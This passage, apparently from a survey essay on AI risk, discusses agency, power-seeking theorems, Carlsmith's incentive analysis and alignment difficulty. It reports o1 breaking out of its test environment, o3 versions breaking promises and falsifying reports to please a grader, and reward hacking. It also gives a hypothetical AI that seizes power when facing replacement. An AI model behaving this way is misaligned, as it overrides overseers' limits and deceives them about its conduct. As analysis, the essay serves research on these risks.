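| Thermostat | Favours one temperature, with almost no intelligence or access | Does not plan | Near zero on all six traits | None |
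| Chess engine that searches ahead | Goal-directed, but can only choose moves | Plans, without strategic awareness | High on planning, low on self-awareness and scale | Low |
| Language model that only predicts text | Intelligent, but not goal-directed | Unclear | Low on most traits | Low |
| The same model in a loop with tools and a task | Has all three pillars | Plans; its awareness depends on its model of the world | Higher on planning and flexibility; scale depends on the task | Medium or high |

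The thermostat is a problem for definitions of agency that consider only behaviour. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute agency to a chess program when it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. By that standard a thermostat has a little agency, since it brings the room back to 20 degrees however often someone opens a window. Carlsmith excludes the thermostat because it has no model of the world with which to plan.

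Agency alone is not sufficient for catastrophe, since a chess engine pursues a goal and endangers nobody. Grey and Segerie likewise attribute the danger to agency combined with other abilities, such as deception.

Language models are harder to classify. Before further training, they only estimate which words are likely to come next, and Bengio and colleagues deny that this involves a goal. But they learned to imitate the writing of people who had goals, and they can continue a text as one of those people would. Companies then usually give them preferences by training them to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Carlsmith leaves open whether a text predictor plans internally, because its output might not show it.

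An ordinary program can turn such a model into an agent:

1. The program gives the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes the next step, such as a command to run or a web page to open.
3. The program carries out that step and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

A task description gives the model a goal, tools give it access, and a stored record gives it lasting memory, all without changing the model itself. Agency therefore belongs to the whole system, and inspectors who examine only the model could miss it. But the goal is written in plain text that people can read and edit, which makes it less alarming than a goal hidden in the model.

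### Superintelligence as a collection of services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued in detail that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He called his alternative *Comprehensive AI Services*. As Matteucci and colleagues describe it, a general and heavily automated research process would produce many specialized products, such as coding assistants, driving systems and predictors of protein structure. The research process might be somewhat agentic, but it would be at least one step away from the outside world. The collection could do anything a superintelligence could, although each product would have only a narrow job.

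Carlsmith gives several reasons to take this possibility seriously. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, and specialized systems may need little understanding of the wider world. He also thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, the self-driving cars he considered had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

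However, a collection of services can itself be an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into smaller jobs. Together these systems pursue profit for the company, though none of them does so alone. This design lets people take over some of the steps, such as the ethical judgement, and watch what passes between the others, but slow human reviewers would hold the system back more and more as its other parts improved.

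Drexler does not claim that dangerous agents are impossible, and he writes of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated" (quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*). His proposal gives more reason to think that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence without a single powerful agent than to think that they will choose to.

### How Scientist AI would work

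Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a question-answering system meant to be general without being an agent. They describe the design mostly in words, but its core is ordinary probability theory.

A *world model* first generates theories that could explain the data. These are sets of statements about causes and effects, and they can include causes that nobody has observed. The world model then weights each theory T by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data D:

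P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T)

Here L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so a theory that takes ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is correct. Unless the question assumes a particular theory, the machine averages over all of them:

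P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one implies that a new drug is harmless and the other gives it a 40 percent chance of damaging the liver. The inference machine would estimate the risk at 20 percent. A system that relied only on the first theory would estimate it at zero, the kind of overconfidence the designers want to avoid.

Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. The system would distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so it could try to explain why a lie appears in its data instead of repeating it as fact.

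The designers do not expect this system to develop goals, because training only adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed body of data, so influencing the world would not improve its score. By contrast, a question-answering system rewarded for accuracy over many years could do better by making the world more predictable. Each question put to the designers' system also has only one correct probability, which leaves it no room to choose an answer for its effects.

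There is an exception when a question contradicts itself or the data. Answering it would require dividing zero by zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective equally well. A hidden agenda could then influence the answer, so the designers want to detect and reject such questions.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence) to pose the dangers they describe. Eliminating any one of them would therefore be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". Scientist AI is meant to have no goal-directedness and very few affordances, because it can only compute probabilities. A self-driving car has goals and access to the road but only narrow intelligence.

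The claim is plausible, but part of it is true almost by definition, because the dangers in question are those of agents that escape human control. It does not cover people who misuse an obedient system, or a society that slowly hands its decisions to machines. The word "most" also matters, because Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude, and that even a system confined to a sealed computer has some access to the world through its operators. Since every pillar comes in degrees, nobody knows how much of one must be removed, which is partly why they restrict two.

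The design is also far from finished. Researchers have so far tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories about particular subjects, and any real network would only approximate the correct probabilities. It might miss a good theory that nobody has thought of, in which case its answers could be wrong without seeming uncertain.

### Whether intelligence and agency would stay apart

Carlsmith worries that planning could emerge even in a system whose makers only want answers. Answering a hard question requires deciding which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Training that rewards good answers may therefore reward planning, and the makers might be unable to tell.

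In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues more broadly that a system that completes long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, must keep redirecting its efforts toward the intended result as unforeseen obstacles appear. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what the system does and leaves open what, if anything, it feels. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that AIs will behave more like agents as companies train them on harder problems.

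Ngo disagrees that agency comes automatically with intelligence. He thinks of it as a set of six abilities that have to develop during training, and doubts that they will appear unless the training selects for them. The human visual system does sophisticated work without pursuing goals of its own, and he can imagine language models that lack all six abilities but answer questions no human can. But he also expects systems that train by acting in complex, open-ended environments to become more agentic. Companies now train models extensively by having them carry out tasks, so his argument is less reassuring about the systems they are building than about others that are possible.

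Even a system with no tendency to plan could become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that users could turn Scientist AI into one, deliberately or by accident, by putting it in a loop of this kind. They propose a second copy as a safeguard, which they say must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They also say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to make superintelligence safe in anyone's hands, but it doesn't show that agency comes with intelligence, because a person has to add the loop. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that the danger is not limited to tools, since anyone who knew how to build a well-behaved superintelligent agent could probably build a badly behaved one with the same methods.

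A tool AI might also recommend that it be turned into an agent, even if it has no desire for freedom. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person controls. The most valuable thing they control may be the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools. If a human reviewer takes half the time needed for a trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed. More generally, a human who takes a fraction h of the total time limits the speed-up to 1/h. Reviewers may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, humans at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won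 because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is more ambitious. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. A clinical trial that can stop early, for instance, may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. If an agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, it can decline to act and do as well as the tool.

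This argument relies on a very broad sense of "agent". Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network concentrates its computation on one part of an image, but a network can do that without preferring any state of the outside world. Choosing experiments is closer to what people worry about, but Bengio and colleagues think a system could use its probabilities to identify the most informative experiment and leave people to run it. That might give scientists much of the benefit, though with the delay that Gwern describes. The argument about usefulness therefore seems stronger than the one about intelligence, and may be enough by itself to explain why companies build agents.

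### Whether long tasks show worrying goals

General-purpose agents are now the main product of the leading AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how demanding their tasks can be. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", the estimated length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time people with relevant expertise need, and the model may finish much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue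 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A system that succeeds at long tasks must be goal-directed in some sense. In any long, skilled task, commands fail, early guesses turn out wrong and plans have to change. Current systems can handle these problems, which is hard to explain if they are only text predictors that happen to be useful. On Ngo's scales, they must have considerable planning and flexibility, at least while they are working.

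It is much less clear that AI agents have worrying goals. Soares calls his own point almost tautological, which limits what it can prove. If wanting something only means reaching it despite obstacles, then an agent that finishes a long programming task wanted to finish it, but this doesn't show whether it wants anything else. A goal becomes worrying when it outlasts the task or reaches far beyond it, and the system pursues it against the wishes of the people in charge.

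Ngo illustrates the difference with someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone does this, because people understand "get a coffee" within ordinary limits. An AI might learn similar limits along with its goals, or it might equally learn to ignore them, and a test that measured only whether the coffee arrived would not show which it had learned.

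The length of a task is a poor guide to how dangerous a goal is. A job that would take a programmer several days can require changes to files in only one folder, while an agent might need only a minute to switch off the software that monitors it.

The tasks also favour skill at problems whose answers a computer can check, as it can in much of mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gaining power over a company or a country would probably depend more on this kind of judgement than on writing correct code, so success on checkable tasks may overstate how well current agents could pursue a large goal if they had one.

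Cases where the obstacle is a boundary set by people are more revealing than long tasks. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still working on its assigned task, so the episode is weak evidence that it had any goal of its own. But it treated the limits of its environment as another problem to solve, and an agent that does this could be dangerous even when pursuing someone else's goal.

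## Why an agent might seek power

An agent that treats the limits of its environment as a problem to solve might eventually treat the people who set those limits as one too. Yet plenty of agents pursue goals without trying to gain power over anyone. The usual argument that advanced AI would be different relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an early example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis that turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to help.

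### Three claims in one definition

Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things. In 2012 Bostrom gave the standard definition, under which something is a convergent instrumental value if having it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. His examples were survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers grouped most of these together as power. A machine cannot pursue its goal once somebody has switched it off, and money, information and computers all help it achieve that goal.

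Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The argument for existential risk has to go further still. He separates three claims, which we can label as follows:

- *Usefulness*: power would make a wide range of goals easier to reach.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would try to get power.
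- *Catastrophic pursuit*: they would try to get so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries. A state that wants power may still not destroy its rivals, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of their people.

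These comparisons show that each claim needs its own support, but not that AI would be as restrained as people, who have scruples an AI might lack. Even the claim that power is useful may be harder to establish than it looks. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support a dangerous form of convergence.

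### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. A simplified example shows how their argument works.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to a single end state. Going right takes it to a room from which it can move on to any of three end states. It then stays where it is forever, and it is patient enough that only the end state matters. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value of each end state independently from the same distribution, for example a random number between 0 and 1. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best one, and three of them lie to the right:

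P(the agent goes right) = 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. The best of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. The position on the left has n = 1 and a power of 1/2, and the room on the right has n = 3 and a power of 3/4. The agent will probably choose the more powerful position, even though nobody designed it to seek power.

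Now suppose the end state on the left is being switched off. If staying on leaves 99 end states open instead of three, the chance that the agent prefers to stay on rises to 99 percent.

The theorems do not require independent draws. Four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the 10 is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the values, the highest one falls in the larger set of futures at least as often as in the smaller set. Their proof requires that the larger set contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one and that no third action lead into either.

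The theorems describe optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the behaviour that real systems learn, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. They conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which comes much closer to a catastrophic pursuit of power.

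### Objections to counting goals

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the theorems establish the wrong thing. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to reach one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity will seek it. Thorstad allowed that agents might value keeping their options open, but denied that this shows they would cause a catastrophe to do so.

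Thorstad also objects to the counting. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the values of these four actions at random, a harmful action ranks highest in three quarters of the results. This is the same calculation as in the example above, but we can't use it to predict what a decent person will do, because a decent person's values aren't random. He thinks designers could likewise shape an AI's values well enough to make most of the shuffled versions irrelevant.

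In his "Dreamland" example, the designers replace the single off state with nine harmless ones, in each of which the machine counts a different flock of sheep. Nine of the twelve end states are now harmless, so by the same reasoning the agent will choose one of them three times in four. If that is right, designers can easily fix the danger by adding harmless states. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off, then its choice doesn't depend on the number of states.

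The objection seems right about the counting, but there is another reason to fear that an agent would resist being switched off. An agent with a goal in the outside world dislikes being off because it can't affect the world in that state, and it would dislike counting sheep for the same reason.

Thorstad also examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions. They proved that an agent will strip a region it cares nothing about whenever this yields resources it can put to better use elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, giving the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. In the model, designers could make the agent place a large weight on the human region, and it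 would then move resources towards people.

Thorstad suggests other remedies, such as capping how much an agent can value anything, or making it averse to risk. Designers could also have it multiply the value of each action by γ, the probability that people would judge the action not to be catastrophic. This might not be enough, because an action worth 1,000 with a γ of 0.1 would score 100 and beat a perfectly safe action worth 50. He also mentions multiplying by γ², which would reduce the riskier action's score to 10. Both versions depend on the agent estimating γ honestly, and therefore on the kind of training that his opponents think is unreliable.

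### When power is not worth the trouble

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants Bostrom two large assumptions: that a superintelligence has desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He still finds little support for predicting catastrophe.

Gallow's main point is that something useful to have may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. Some people reply that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because the risk of failure is a reason against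 a plan for an agent with almost any goal, and that risk usually falls as the agent becomes more capable.

Gallow then calculates which choices random desires would favour. He gives every possible world W a random value, with the same average and spread for each. If P(W) is the probability that an action leads to world W, the action's expected value varies from one random set of desires to another in proportion to

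√(Σ P(W)²).

This comes to 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an action that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. Both actions have the same value on average, but the value of the certain one varies twice as much, so it is more likely to be the best of three or more options and also more likely to be the worst. An agent with random desires therefore tends to choose actions that leave less to chance.

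Gallow concedes that the agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that give it more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Improving its own mind might leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. Gallow also lets agents care about what they do along the way, so one that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to fight humanity.

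It is unclear how reassuring this is, because companies do not pick goals at random. Gallow himself thinks it reasonable to expect that an AI trained for a task would want to do it. If the task is a long project in the outside world, money and computers will help far more often than they would with a random desire.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming random goals. It argues from premises about persistence that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. But it concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. A small one would give an agent some reason to escape human control, though perhaps not enough to act on.

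Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject one of the biases that Gallow accepts. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by its present goal will still usually count a future change of goal as a loss.

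### Power over what?

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that the case for power-seeking relies on confusing different meanings of "power". The word can mean control over things people need, such as oxygen, money or other people's labour. It can also mean being able to reach one's goal even if something goes wrong. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of this power than one who would miss the flight. In a third sense, an agent is powerful if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed.

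They concede that an agent with a distant goal will usually try to make its plans robust and will probably want to survive until it has finished. But they doubt that robustness generally requires control over what people need. A great mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars, but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. An AI that wants to calculate π needs a supply of chips, and might get them most reliably by keeping the human economy healthy.

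The last example is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that depended on the economy might want to control it. Levinstein and Rushing accept that seizing power could be an AI's best plan if people threatened its survival or used a material it needed in great quantities. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced general AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, though they did not derive this figure from a calculation.

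Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers both Gallow and Thorstad. He measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, and some others as well, an agent whose goal is unknown is more likely to choose the first. If that position lets the agent shift the odds a little further in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

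Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which limit the result. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three at 1/6.

| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
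| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the first position and the hard-to-please agent takes the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception because no agent that maximizes expected value would prefer anything else to it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The case for power-seeking is therefore much stronger if an AI has a good chance of controlling everything than if it is one of many strong rivals. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. Sometimes it does not. For example, if a group of friends will all agree to whatever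 pizza toppings anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

### When a grab for power would pay

These arguments mostly concern agents in general. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith asks what would have to be true of a particular AI for it to seek power, and admits that his earlier work was too vague about this. He sorts the conditions into prerequisites of agency, motivation and incentive.

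The agency prerequisites begin with the ability to plan. Planning must also drive the AI's behavior, since a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The AI must stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must actually consider seizing power. Most employees never think about embezzling and would reject the idea if they did. Carlsmith would be more worried about an AI that has not yet thought of seizing power but would like the idea.

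The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world and looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or come close, because a good artificial employee would need most of these traits.

Carlsmith is much less sure about incentives. An AI with some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal ten million dollars. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

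We can turn this into a rough formula. Let p be the chance that the grab succeeds, A the value of the power gained, F the value of the outcome if it fails, I the AI's aversion to the means, and S the value of its best lawful option. If it maximizes expected value, it will seize power when

p × A + (1 − p) × F − I > S.

Carlsmith does not assume that an AI calculates in exactly this way, but the formula shows how the factors trade off.

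Suppose a freight company's AI has the goal of moving as many parcels as possible, whether or not anyone needs them. Its makers wanted it to serve customers, so it is misaligned. It values being switched off at 0, its normal job at 40, and control of all the world's factories and warehouses at 100. If it tries to take control and fails, people switch it off. The table keeps this goal fixed and changes the other numbers.

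| Situation | Chance of success | Lawful option | Aversion to the means | Value of the grab | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good security | 20% | 40 | 10 | 10 | Cooperates |
| Poor security | 90% | 40 | 10 | 80 | Seizes power |
| Good security, replacement due soon | 20% | 5 | 10 | 10 | Seizes power |
| Poor security, strong aversion | 90% | 40 | 60 | 30 | Cooperates |

With good security, the AI would seem cooperative, and its owners could learn little from its good record about what it would do if the security failed. If they planned to replace it, it could also suddenly become dangerous, since it would have much less to lose.

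The numbers also show why safety need not depend on perfect values or perfect security. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. People already use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

Much of the older literature on AI risk concentrates on a case in which neither kind of control does much. If a superintelligence could take over the world easily and in many different ways, p would be close to 1. It could probably also find a route that did not conflict with its scruples, so I would be close to 0. The condition then reduces to

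A > S.

The AI would need only a slight preference for running the world over its best lawful option. Under these conditions, even weak instrumental convergence would be enough to give it a reason to seek power, which agrees with Tarsney's finding about absolute power.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position if AI improved extremely fast. But he does not think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have been working on security and could help monitor the superintelligence.

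### Goals that give little reason to seek power

An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to steal extra computers, even if they would help. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world would delay the milk. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that cares only about its next state is no more likely to move towards the larger set of options than the smaller one.

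Carlsmith thinks many commercially useful tasks, including much of the work of guarding other AI systems, are too short to give an AI much reason for a large power grab. But customers may also want an AI to help a company grow over five years. An AI could also develop longer-term goals by accident, for instance if it took an instruction to be harmless to mean minimizing harm in the distant future.

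Bounded goals also help, by reducing how much an AI gains from seizing power. Suppose the freight AI is nearly satisfied with its normal job, so that controlling the world is worth only 41 to it instead of 100. With an aversion of 10, it would never seize power, because even certain success would be worth 31, less than the 40 it gets from its normal job. Without the aversion, it would seize power only if its chance of success were above 40/41, or about 98 percent.

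A bounded goal is less of a safeguard if an AI has little reason not to take over. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make just one paperclip and takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded. If it was already 99.9999 percent sure, takeover could improve its chances by at most one in a million. Any appreciable risk or scruple would outweigh that gain, but an AI with neither might take over anyway.

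Developers could forbid an AI from using certain means, whatever its goal. The standard worry is that a clever AI would get around a rule against lying, for example, by misleading people in ways that did not count as lying under its own definition. Carlsmith thinks the problem might be manageable if developers had good control over an AI's scruples. They could then forbid lying, manipulation, hacking, taking over, and anything else that people would object to at the time. But they couldn't forbid every kind of power-seeking, because an AI that runs a company has to win customers and control money. It would need an aversion specifically to power that people did not mean to give it, which is much harder to define than a simple limit such as a ten-minute deadline.

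## Alignment difficulty and opacity

An aversion to unintended power protects people only if developers can train it into a system and check that they have succeeded. Discussions of "the alignment problem" often conflate three problems. A system may be *misaligned*, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Alignment may be *difficult*, meaning that available methods often fail to produce a capable system without such tendencies. And a system may be *opaque*, meaning that people cannot tell what it is computing, what it wants or what it will do.

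Misalignment, alignment difficulty and opacity can each occur without the others. A thermostat wired backwards heats a room that is already too hot, so it is misaligned, but anyone can see the fault and swap the wires. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. A method that usually fails could also happen to produce an aligned system, and nobody would be able to confirm that it was aligned.

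### How a system acquires the wrong goal

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, which is called *misspecification*. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game Coast Runners and rewarded it for points. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Language models can also find ways to score highly on a task without solving it as intended. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reward hacking".

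A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "run to the right" fitted the training equally well, and the agent learned the second. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to where it used to be. This is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent could still cross the level well but pursued the wrong goal.

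The two faults need different remedies. A better reward would have fixed the boat's behaviour, but the coin agent's reward was already correct. That agent needed more varied training, with coins in many places. Knowing in advance which of several possible goals a system will pick up would help. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features drive what agents carry over to new situations. That gives some hope of predicting misgeneralisation, although a language model's goals could depend on far more features than those of an agent in a simple game.

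### Pushing an imperfect goal too hard

A small error in a goal may do little harm until a system pursues the goal hard enough. Suppose a planning system divides 100 units of land between factories and farms. People need both, so their welfare is √(factories × farms), but the system's goal counts only factories. A weak planner might increase the factories' land from 10 units to 50, which raises welfare from 30 to 50. A strong planner would continue past that point. Welfare falls back to 30 when factories have 90 units, and to zero when they have all 100, because people starve without farms.

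Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine an extreme version, on which "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," leads to human extinction. They reconstruct the argument for it in four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
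2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings. The agent might also kill them early to stop them from interfering.
4. Restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. It could act through people, copy itself, break the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw.

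Kovarik and colleagues identify five conditions that a formal model would need to meet before anyone could use it to test the argument. They take no position on whether the argument is right.

| The model must ... | An example that fails |
|---|---|
| be an attempt at a reasonably accurate picture of the thing studied | Chess as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
| not treat the things people care about as basic units | A game in which the agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
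| let the agent modify or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
| include outcomes that represent human extinction | Coast Runners, where the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| offer at least one way around restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Any one of four things would satisfy the last condition: other agents that react flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are part of the environment, or workings the designer does not know about.

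Each condition a model has to meet makes it more complicated. To prove anything, experts would also have to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show rigorously that they are near-optimal. They can do this for simple problems and some kinds of poker. The real world meets the other conditions, but it is too complicated for such proofs. The simple models behind the theorems on power-seeking can be solved, but the example with four end states contains no people who could go extinct. Experiments don't solve the problem either, because a realistic one might require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the risk, if real, is invisible to current scientific methods.

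Nobody can test this argument, so it remains unconfirmed, but the lack of a proof is only weak evidence against it if proofs would be out of reach anyway. The hypothesis concerns the limit of unbounded optimisation and does not estimate how much optimisation is dangerous, so a real superintelligence might stop far short of a dangerous level. The step from an imperfect goal to disruption also relies on instrumental convergence and is open to the same objections.

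Critics may find the opening step dated, since developers no longer try to write human values as formulas. They train models on examples and people's judgements, and the models learn what "happiness" means well enough to discuss it. Kovarik and colleagues reply that repeated human feedback is itself an optimization target. A system trained this way for long enough is maximizing human approval, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them.

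### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores what a model produces. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. This is the problem of the coin again, except that nobody can simply move the coin. In the full paper on their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second kind of model a *reward-seeker*. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how its behaviour changes:

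1. An AI writes thousands of artificial memos, articles and papers set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks.

If R is the share of answers that have some feature, the measure is

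gap = R(grader wants it, other party does not) − R(other party wants it, grader does not).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because in early trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They began with choices that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

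In the next, more consequential test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

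The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so 87 percent was close to its normal behavior. The 9 percent figure is more troubling because it would look like honesty in an ordinary test. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

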